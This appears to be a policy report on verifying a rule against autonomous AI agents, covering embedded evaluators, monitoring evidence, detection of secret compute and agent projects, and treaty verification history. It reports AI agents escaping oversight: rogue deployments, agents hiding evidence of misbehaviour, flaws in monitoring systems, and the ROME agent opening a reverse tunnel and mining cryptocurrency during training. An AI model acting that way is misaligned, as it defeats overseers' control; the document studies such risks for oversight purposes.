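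OpenAI's programme began a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, using samples of the run's checkpoints, rollouts and monitoring records. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team that will study, among other things, whether models try to subvert their developer's controls during internal deployment.

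| Evaluator | Team and time | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, continuing | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams; staff may talk freely | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information; what staff say needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |
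| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts; OpenAI decides on further requests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would be a serious problem under a tool-only rule, because those are the models that outsiders can't test. Transluce will give its full findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A law could require that the regulator receive them too, which would protect trade secrets and still let someone outside the company see the evidence.

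Redactions have already limited what the public can learn. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them because, it said, the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and how much they mattered, but a rival company or government would still have to trust METR about the evidence it couldn't see.

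### An earlier look at internal agents

METR had already led an exercise that comes closer to an inspection of internal agents. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether the companies' internal agents could have started a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could have started small ones, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. It expected this to change within months.

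A rogue deployment differs from a violation of a tool-only rule, which somebody at the company may have permitted. The exercise still shows that four competitors will tell the same outsider a good deal about their internal agents, though on terms that favored the companies. Any company could have withdrawn without METR telling the public, and METR accepted some redactions that it did not mention in the report. It also admits leaving out some unflattering claims that were hard to defend fully and not very relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. An inspector under a binding rule could not let a developer withdraw without public notice, because withdrawal would be a warning sign.

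### Objections to the arrangement

Some critics object that evaluators have no power. *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), in which the Chinese site Phoenix (凤凰网) summarises a CNBC report, quotes Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean and expert on bank supervision. Amodei had cited as a precedent the bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Hill replied that those supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close. Evaluators can only investigate and report. If the company also chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, the arrangement looks to Hill like an internal compliance department. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but says they can force a developer to make an informed decision before release.

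The lack of a veto matters less for verification than for safety, because an inspector only has to see and report violations, and a regulator can then order the company to stop. Hill also concedes that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and that critics often accuse them of growing too close to the banks.

Whether outside evaluators are independent is harder to settle. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too many personal ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company can't take back. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It took no payment for the Hugging Face investigation and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, which partly addresses concerns about money but not Gyges's point about authority. A company that can end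 an evaluator's access can do so just before starting something it wants to hide, and only a law or a binding contract could prevent that.

Critics of OpenAI's safety programme focus on how much access the outside evaluators get. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, its team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short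 of Altman's promise in September, and Transluce says its own access is not "employee-like".

Approved staff lists matter more for a tool-only rule than for the present pilots, because someone looking for a hidden agent project needs to meet engineers who are not on the list. Researchers studying a model's behavior can learn most of what they need from the model and its records.

### What an evaluator could examine

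None of these teams has the job of proving that a company runs no agents, and all of them work at companies that openly use agents. An evaluator with that job and full access could use several kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compute allocation | Chips that run a model for no customer | Agents on one small server, or on chips that also serve customers |
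| Code history | Changes made all night, or faster than a person could write them | Agents' work that employees submit as their own |
| Access rights | Software accounts that can start jobs or change code without approval | An agent that uses an employee's account |
| Logs of model calls | Long sessions with no message from a person | Calls that bypass the log, and entries that someone has deleted |
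| Interviews | The purpose of a project and how staff really work | Agents that the staff don't know about; staff who lie |
| Internal messages | Casual remarks about what ran overnight | Conversations in person or on private phones |

Compute records are much weaker evidence about internal agent use than about large training runs. If inspectors verified 90 per cent of a month's chip-hours on the 10,000-chip cluster described earlier, the unverified chip-hours would still equal 1,000 chips running all month. That is 125 eight-chip servers, each able to run agents around the clock.

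Access rights look more promising, because an agent can't change the company's code or start a training job without credentials. An evaluator could ask for a list of every account that can do either and check which ones belong to people. But the agents on the German wiki made edits under an administrator's name, and an employee could deliberately let an agent work under their own. Requiring a physical key or a fingerprint for each important action would make this harder, but it would also inconvenience everyone who obeys the rule.

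Logs of model calls are probably the best single source of evidence. The developer runs the scaffold as well as the model, so it can tell which calls belong together and which messages came from a person, unlike a company that serves outside customers. Suppose six evaluators each read 50 randomly chosen sessions a day for 20 working days and find no forbidden agent in the 6,000 sessions. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper bound of 0.05 per cent on the share of sessions that involve one. If the company's staff start two million sessions a month, up to 1,000 of them could still involve forbidden agents. Sorting the sessions by length first would help, as it does with customers' records.

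All of these checks depend on complete logs, and outsiders have found vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor internal agents. METR's *Updates* lists two tests from 2026. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported on a similar three-week test at OpenAI that also found new vulnerabilities. Both companies wanted their monitoring to work because it protects them from their own agents, but a developer hiding agents would not have that motive. METR has also warned that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehavior, and it advises companies to protect their logging tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An evaluator could ask for a second copy of the log, kept on a machine that neither the company's staff nor its agents can alter,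 and compare the two.

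## How could a secret agent project be discovered?

Embedded evaluators can read logs and question staff only at the sites they know about. A developer that wanted to break a tool-only rule could run its agents elsewhere, perhaps through a second company with its own rented servers, while giving evaluators full access to everything it had declared. To find out whether a declaration is complete, inspectors need evidence that the developer leaves unintentionally.

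Some of these signs show only that someone is using a lot of computing power. Others suggest that the work involves agents, and a few appear only after the project has built an agent.

| Sign | What it points to | Innocent explanation | Smallest project it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips missing from sales or customs records | Large computing | Resale, storage or careless bookkeeping | A few dozen chips, if the records are good |
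| Heavy use of power | Large computing | A factory or a cryptocurrency mine | About 10,000 H100s |
| Construction and cooling equipment | Large computing | An ordinary cloud data centre | About 10,000 H100s |
| Purchases of training environments | Agent training | Testing a permitted coding tool | A small team that buys from outside suppliers |
| Hiring | Agent training | The same engineers build permitted tools | About a dozen recruits |
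| Thousands of sandboxes running at once | Agent training | A software company testing its own code | One training run on a few dozen chips |
| Unusual network traffic | Agents at work | A hacked server | One agent that breaks a firewall's rules |
| Leaked results | A working agent | Exaggeration, or a lawful tool | Any size, once somebody talks |
| Automated conduct online | A working agent | Ordinary bots, or someone else's agent | One agent |

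The limits for power and cooling are based on a measurement. The others are rough judgements, because nobody appears to have tested how well purchases, hiring or sandboxes reveal an undeclared project.

### Finding the buildings

AI chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky outdoor equipment to remove it. According to its *Methodology*, the research group Epoch AI identifies sites from satellite images by looking for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation around one building. At a Google site in Omaha, the group's estimate of cooling capacity, based on seven cooling towers, almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026 (plausible range 30 to 79 per cent).

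Most of these sites were never secret. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then uses images to work out the details. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that such images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. In one case it describes, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at the Memphis data centre of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had been offered permits for 15. The photographs exposed a violation at a data centre whose location was already publicly known.

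Smaller data centres are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a test in which a classifier working from satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 10,000 H100s can fit into 2,000 square metres, and cooling towers look out of place on a building that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled units like those on hotels and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre container.

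Electricity records have much the same limit, because a small cluster is hard to pick out from other users. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit them all. But 100 H100s need only about 0.1 megawatts. Between 10,000 and 30,000 data centres draw more than that, and millions of ordinary businesses use as much.

Even the 10-megawatt limit may be optimistic. It comes from a single study of sites that nobody was trying to hide. Epoch AI also notes that Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* does not rule out that a developer trying to conceal its site could hide 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

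*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme form of concealment, a data centre with 100,000 H100s on the seabed. In most coastal waters, currents would spread the heat so well that the surface would warm by less than its natural variation. Construction would be much harder to hide, because only about 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables the site would need. Repairs would also be a problem. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, something interrupted the work about every three hours, and many such faults need a person to unplug or clean a part. Teague and colleagues think a cheater would do better to disguise a data centre as an ordinary industrial building.

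A secret agent project may not need a large building. MIRI's draft agreement would leave 16 H100s undeclared, which is enough to train an existing model on agent traces. They would draw roughly 16 kilowatts, far less than a supermarket. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis which found that about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100s to develop. Scher calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Satellites and power records can therefore limit how big a secret project grows, which matters if the developer wants to train a frontier model from scratch or run thousands of agents. But they can't rule out that someone is turning a public model into an agent.

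### Following the chips

For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than look for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared site. For chips already sold, Scher and colleagues suggest collecting several years of sales records from manufacturers and distributors. They expect even classified government programmes to have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

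Existing records of who owns AI chips have large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but on the order of a million chips could still have no known owner.

Chip smuggling into China is the best evidence of how many chips can evade government controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had moved chips with the combined computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China in breach of American export controls, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median estimate is right, more than half of the smuggled computing power appeared in neither.

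Smugglers leave other traces in trade records and online advertisements. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 advertisements for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stock figures implied around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS considers these figures patchy and probably unreliable. Neither the trade gap nor the advertisements show where the chips are now or what they compute.

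Chip manufacturers may not know where their chips end up either. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers had taken computers with the company's chips into China, and said the problem lay with "our customers' customers' customer". The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia had tried to check its shipments to one buyer, Megaspeed, whose computers often sat in boxes for weeks or months before anyone installed them. Huang said Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the US Justice Department is still investigating. An inspector enforcing a tool-only rule would face the same difficulty, because a refusal to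 allow an inspection is suspicious but doesn't show where any chip went.

An international agreement should work better than export controls, because the country receiving the chips would also have promised to report them. But chips already smuggled would still be there when the agreement took effect. Even the low estimate of 290,000 H100-equivalents is enough for about 18,000 clusters of 16.

### Many small sites

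Distributed training, in which chips at several sites train one model together, makes large projects harder to find. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that sites with as few as 5,000 chips might jointly carry out a large training run, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. The 10,000-chip run in the earlier example could then take place at two sites of about 5 megawatts each, both apparently too small for satellites to detect. Exchanging data between the sites would slow the run, so it would probably take longer than 30 days.

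Agentic reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pretraining. Each rollout can run separately, and a site that produces rollouts only has to receive the changed weights and send back the results, so the sites exchange relatively little data. An intelligence agency watching the connections between sites might notice transfers at regular intervals, but a company's nightly backups would look similar.

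Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the data that can enter or leave each group of, say, 128 chips. The limit would leave room for a model's answers but not for the much larger volume of data that chips exchange when they train together. This could stop a developer from secretly linking several declared sites for training. It would be less effective against rollouts, because they are inference, and would have no effect on chips that inspectors have never seen.

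### How ROME's team noticed its agent

Inspectors are less familiar with signs of agent training than with signs of large computing, but one well-documented case shows how a sign of agent training can appear and how people first misread it. The case involves ROME, an open model for programming and other computer work that was trained on more than a million agent trajectories. Its technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident, which occurred while the model was being trained in sandboxes.

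Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or an intruder. But the violations kept recurring at irregular times across several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular rollouts in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the actions that caused it. In one case it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer reach back in past the firewall. It had also used the team's chips to mine cryptocurrency, and neither action was requested in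 any task.

A firewall raised the alarm, not the measurements that developers normally watch during training. It detected forbidden traffic but did not identify the source as an agent. An outsider who saw only the alerts would have had good reason to accept the team's first explanation, because hackers also open tunnels and mine cryptocurrency on other people's servers. The training logs showed that an agent was responsible, but a developer with a secret project would keep such logs private.

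A regulator could require cloud companies to report such alerts and to ask customers to explain them. This would work only on rented servers and would catch only agents that misbehave, since an agent that stayed inside its sandbox would not trigger an alert.

Sandboxes may be a steadier sign. ROME's system can run tens of thousands of them at once, and a company that rents out the computers would see a customer starting and stopping them in large batches. But sandboxes usually run on ordinary processors, which a register of AI chips would not include. Purchases of training environments are easier to avoid. ROME's team built its own programming tasks from more than 20,000 public software projects, and a secret project could do the same without any supplier knowing.

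People tend to discover agents' online activity late, as they did with OpenAI's agents on the German wiki. By then, a secret project could have finished its work.

### What insiders know

People who work on a project know things that satellite images and customs records don't show. The engineer who writes the reward programs knows whether they score translations or whole office jobs, and the accountant knows whether there is a second set of servers. But a careful developer would tell each of them as little as possible, so staff who maintain the sandboxes might honestly believe they are testing a coding assistant.

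Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes one of the few methods that need no new technology. Suppose each staff member has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18 per cent, for a team of 20, and 87 per cent for a team of 200. If agents do most of the work and only five people supervise them, the chance falls to 5 per cent. The real figures could be much lower, because a developer would choose its most loyal people for a secret project.

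The law gives these people uneven protection. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. That may leave out an engineer who builds training environments. The act also requires the largest developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. The state's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of state or federal law, but running agents in secret is not in itself illegal today, so an employee who exposed it might have no protection. A tool-only law would help by making the project unlawful. The EU's AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to breaches of the Act.

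Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade someone to risk their career. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests asylum for whistleblowers in a secret government project and their families.

Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes, though often late. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of Israel's nuclear weapons work, about two decades after Israel is thought to have built its first bomb. He spent 18 years in prison for the disclosure. The Soviet biological weapons programme had also run for many years before a senior scientist defected in 1989 and revealed it. Informants can also be wrong or dishonest. An Iraqi defector known as Curveball told German intelligence about mobile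 biological weapons laboratories, which the United States cited in its case for war in 2003. He later admitted making them up.

Inspectors could interview staff without waiting for someone to come forward. They could ask several engineers separately what they built last month and who used it, then compare the answers with each other and with the records. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview facility staff. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but if that country's government runs the project, the official's presence would also discourage honest answers. Polygraphs would add little, because scientists have not established that they work for screening.

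Inspectors first have to know whom to interview. Scher thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to notice when a group of them changes jobs. A sudden stop in publications can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the work had become secret. This clue would be weaker now because AI companies already keep much of their research to themselves.

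A tip or a suspicious move then has to lead to a visit. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. No state has ever used this power, so it is an untested model.

### Combining the signs

Weak signs can add up. Suppose intelligence analysts give heavy power use a 20 per cent chance of exposing a secret project within a year, hiring a 30 per cent chance, and sandbox traffic a 10 per cent chance. If the three are independent, the project escapes only if all of them fail:

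*P*(detection) = 1 − (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9) = 1 − 0.504 ≈ 50 per cent

The result depends heavily on whether hiring, power use and sandbox traffic are independent signs. If power use and sandbox traffic exposed only projects that hiring would also have exposed, the combined chance of discovery would be 30 per cent, the same as for hiring alone.

A developer can also disguise all three signs at once by moving the project into a declared data centre where it already trains lawful coding tools. The site's power use is expected, the new recruits appear to be working on the permitted product, and the sandboxes look like part of its testing. The chance of detection from each sign falls to almost zero, and so does the combined chance. An analyst who didn't know about the move would still calculate a 50 per cent chance of detection. If half of all violators hid their projects this way, the average chance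 would be about 25 per cent.

The move brings the project within reach of the inspectors who check the declared site's logs and chip-hours, and people working on the project could still reveal it. If a report from staff has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the project at either site, the total chance of discovery rises from 50 to 60 per cent for a separate site and from almost zero to 20 per cent for a project inside the declared data centre.

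## What does the Biological Weapons Convention teach about banning a purpose?

A secret project to build an autonomous agent inside a declared data centre could use the same chips, sandboxes and engineers as lawful work on coding tools there. Governments met a similar problem with biological weapons, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow germs for a weapon. They banned the weapons anyway, in a treaty that makes the ban depend on purpose and provides for no inspections. That treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, came into force in March 1975 and now has 189 member states, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

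### Types and quantities

Article I, as reproduced by UNODA, bars states from ever developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or retaining biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A second clause bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes.

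Under the article, whether a laboratory may hold a microbe depends on its purpose. It may keep anthrax bacteria to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. This allows medical work to continue, and because the article doesn't list forbidden microbes, it also covers those discovered or engineered after 1972. Outsiders can check whether a laboratory has more of a microbe than its stated purpose requires, as a vaccine laboratory would if it grew thousands of litres of anthrax. But protective purposes include defence against a biological attack, and a defence programme has good reason to work with the strains an attacker would choose.

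A legislator could write a tool-only rule in the same form. It would forbid training environments, agent traces and unsupervised running time of types and in quantities that a developer can't justify by its permitted products. The test would work best against developers with narrow products, such as a company that sells a program for summarising contracts and would struggle to justify 40,000 simulated offices. It would be weaker against a company that sells a general coding assistant, which might well justify 40,000 coding sandboxes.

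AI differs from biology in several ways, one of which makes the AI inspector's job easier. Article I bans a purpose, and testing a flask can identify the strain but not what its owner plans to do with it. Under a capability rule like Aguirre's, an inspector may only need to know whether a model can work for 15 hours without supervision, which tests on its weights can show. Only rules about deployment or intent raise the same difficulty as Article I.

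An agent project contains nothing as incriminating as a warhead full of anthrax. Its nearest equivalent is the scaffold, which is ordinary software with many lawful uses. Some of the governments that joined the convention also no longer wanted the weapon they were giving up, whereas AI developers would have to give up something they use every day. The United States, for example, had decided to end its offensive programme in 1969, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a study from the US National Defense University.

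### Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its weapons programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make drugs and vaccines. The treaty required no declarations that other states could check. A state that suspected a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

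In April and May 1979, anthrax broke out in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military biological site. The authorities blamed infected meat. The United States suspected a leak from the site, but the American biologist Matthew Meselson had doubts, according to the National Security Archive. His doubts grew when a Russian-speaking American professor who had been living in the city reported seeing nothing unusual. Even proof of a leak would not have proved a violation because, as other scientists pointed out, the leak could have come from defensive research, which the treaty permits.

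Thirteen years after the outbreak, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that an accident at a military biological weapons laboratory had caused it, as the Jamestown Foundation reported, and in 1992 he promised to end the programme. Russian and American researchers later reached the same conclusion after two years of interviewing survivors and studying Russian health records. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* gives the death toll as 68. The researchers could do this work only because the Soviet Union had collapsed.

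The Soviet case also shows the risk of relying on staff to report violations. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. If 10,000 of them had each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exposing it in a given year, at least one report that year would have been almost certain (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 per cent). Yet no senior scientist revealed it until one defected in 1989, 14 years after the treaty came into force. Either each person's chance of exposing it was far smaller, or the same secrecy and fear kept everyone silent, so that adding staff hardly raised the risk of exposure. An AI company in an open society would find it harder to keep its employees quiet, but a government project might not.

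### What exposed Iraq's programme

Iraq signed the convention but did not ratify it until 1991, after losing the Gulf War. The Security Council then gave UN inspectors the right to enter any site and examine any record. Iraq at first admitted only to defensive research. It said Al Hakam, its main production plant for biological weapons, made animal feed, and inspectors who visited in 1991 could not prove otherwise.

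The inspectors made their breakthrough with trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for hospitals, but its hospitals used only a small fraction of that amount, and many tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons. The following month Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and Iraq admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents. Inspectors supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

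The inspectors showed that Iraq was lying without needing direct knowledge of anyone's intentions. In line with the wording of Article I, they compared a quantity with its stated purpose and found it far too large. This still took four years, with powers that a state would normally accept only after a military defeat.

Inspectors of AI developers could make the same kind of comparison with chip-hours, sandboxes and purchases of training environments. It would be most useful for detecting a project that trains a large agent from scratch, because a small fine-tuning run would not stand out in a large company's accounts.

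### The 21 measures

In September 1991 the convention's members set up the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts, known as VEREX, to look for ways to verify compliance. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993, and its *Report* (1993) lists 21 possible measures, including watching publications, satellite surveillance, declarations, interviews, audits, laboratory samples, and continuous monitoring by instruments or resident staff. Many of these measures have counterparts in proposals for AI.

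The experts judged each measure partly by whether it could distinguish permitted from prohibited work. They agreed that no single measure could do this conclusively, and that some were inherently unable to do it alone. They also studied five combinations of measures, such as declarations with shared intelligence, satellite images and visits. Some combinations gave inspectors a better idea of where to look, but some weaknesses remained whatever the experts combined, and certain combinations made them worse.

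Many of the measures also needed agreed lists of microbes and quantities, which the experts found hard to draw up. A treaty can ban a purpose without specifying details, but inspectors need to know what to count.

The group concluded that the measures could be useful "to varying degrees" in building confidence. It did not estimate how often any of them would catch a violator, and its mandate did not include designing a complete system. Running a secret weapons programme to test inspectors would be unethical and illegal. Detection is easier to test in AI verification, because researchers can run a disguised training job and see whether a classifier catches it.

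### Why the United States rejected inspections

Negotiations on a binding protocol began in 1995. The chairman's 218-page final draft combined declarations, visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001, more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part backed it as the basis for an agreement. The United States then rejected it and said no changes could make it acceptable.

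In a 2001 speech in Geneva, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, the American negotiator Donald Mahley said his main objection to the protocol was the number of places that could make biological weapons. Almost any biological facility of some size could do so, he said, and the United States alone had thousands or even tens of thousands, which opened, closed and moved too often for a list to stay accurate. States would declare a nearly random selection of these facilities, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that selection. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to cheat.

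The numbers support part of this argument. If inspectors could visit 100 of 20,000 relevant sites a year, each site would have a 0.5 per cent chance of a visit in any year and about a 5 per cent chance over ten years. Even a visit might not show whether a site was complying. Mahley said American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and found that even these would not give useful, accurate or complete information.

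He also argued that inspections would put honest organisations at risk. A visitor could learn a drug company's capacity or production methods from the layout of its equipment, and declarations could expose weaknesses in the American biological defence programme, the largest of any country in the talks. AI developers make a similar argument about their data recipes. Two trial inspections provided some evidence against his argument. The Netherlands and Canada had run one at a vaccine plant during the VEREX talks, and the United Kingdom had run the other at a pharmaceutical pilot plant. All three governments reported that the access had not compromised commercial secrets. But both trials were cooperative and the governments judged the results themselves, so the trials can't show what a hostile inspector would learn.

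In June, when the United States had already voiced its doubts, the European Union said it did not agree that the protocol's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, according to the Acronym Institute. Three British academics, Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), gave the most detailed reply in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, which called the decision a huge mistake. They saw the protocol as one part of a "web of deterrence", together with export controls, protective equipment and a firm response to any use of the weapons. No part would be enough alone, but together they could persuade a government that a secret programme was not worth the risk.

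That November John Bolton, a senior American official, said the protocol would give violators a "safe harbor" by letting them publicly claim to comply. Pearson, Dando and Sims replied in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference* (2002) that he had ignored the compulsory declarations and the procedures for following up anything suspicious. They thought violators would probably stay out of the protocol because joining would make exposure more likely.

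This reply concedes to Mahley that if violators stayed out, inspectors would spend their time in countries that obeyed the rules, although other states would have learned where to look from a refusal to join. The two sides also had different standards for adequate verification. The United States wanted to know whether the protocol could establish that a state complied, while the protocol's supporters wanted to make cheating riskier than it was without inspections.

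### A new attempt in 2026

Verification was off the agenda for about two decades. In 2022 the member states created a working group to strengthen the convention, and verification is one of the group's seven topics. The group decides by consensus, so any state can block a result. At its August 2026 session the United States questioned wording about "legally binding" measures, and Iran and Russia had raised objections at earlier sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

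By the end of that session the delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of their draft report. They have five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, to agree on the rest. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports a warning from Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who chaired the 2022 conference, that the whole process could implode if they fail. The draft proposes another working group to discuss what verification might involve, so agreeing on the report would not bring inspections.

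In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a longtime observer of the talks, reports that no document followed. At an event in Geneva that December, American officials described AI that could help states fill in their voluntary reports, flag worrying research and monitor supply chains. The lead speaker discussed verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it with AI.

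Some experts are more hopeful about the politics than about the technology. In *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, Fluegel (2025) notes that Russia called the proposal "brilliant", and he urges other states to use the American interest. But he also says that nobody expects AI to close the gap alone, and that some specialists think true verification may be impossible. AI could compare far more trade records and publications than people can, which might have exposed Iraq's growth medium sooner. It would help less with a laboratory whose records are consistent with making either a vaccine or a weapon.

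### What the ban achieved without inspections

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit. The convention's share is hard to measure because germs are also unreliable weapons that can infect the side that uses them. The ban does seem to have changed what governments say in public. The Soviet Union and Iraq hid their programmes and claimed the work was defensive or civilian, and no government now openly says it wants such weapons.

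An unverified tool-only rule could have some of the same effects. Companies could no longer advertise general agents, investors would be wary of funding them, and an employee who discovered a secret project would know that it was illegal. But the norm would be weaker at the start, because most people find the deliberate spread of disease repugnant and few feel that way about software that repairs a program overnight.

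A hidden violation could also do more damage. The Soviet programme did not slow other countries' medical research. A developer that secretly used agents for AI research could pull ahead of those that had stopped, which would give honest developers a reason to cheat too.

### How chemical inspectors manage

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also defines what it bans by purpose. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted use and holds types and quantities that fit that use. Yet its inspectors have inspected ordinary chemical plants thousands of times.

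They can do this because the treaty adds lists and thresholds to the general ban. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and dyes, and one chemical step turns it into mustard gas. A plant that makes more than one tonne of it a year must declare it, and inspectors may visit if the plant makes more than ten. For the most dangerous chemicals, including nerve agents, a country may hold at most one tonne in total for research, medicine and protection. The general ban still makes a new nerve agent illegal if it is not on the lists.

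Mahley explained why he thought the same method could not work in biology. For economic reasons, the ingredients for chemical weapons are made in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the substances are toxic and corrosive. Governments could therefore require every such plant to be listed, and any unlisted plant that inspectors found would be suspicious in itself. It also helped politically that the Cold War had just ended and that chemical companies had worked with negotiators on inspections they could accept.

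The Chemical Weapons Convention's verification system is much better at checking declared chemicals than at finding undeclared ones. Syria joined the treaty in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Investigators from the treaty's own organisation later concluded that the Syrian air force had used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

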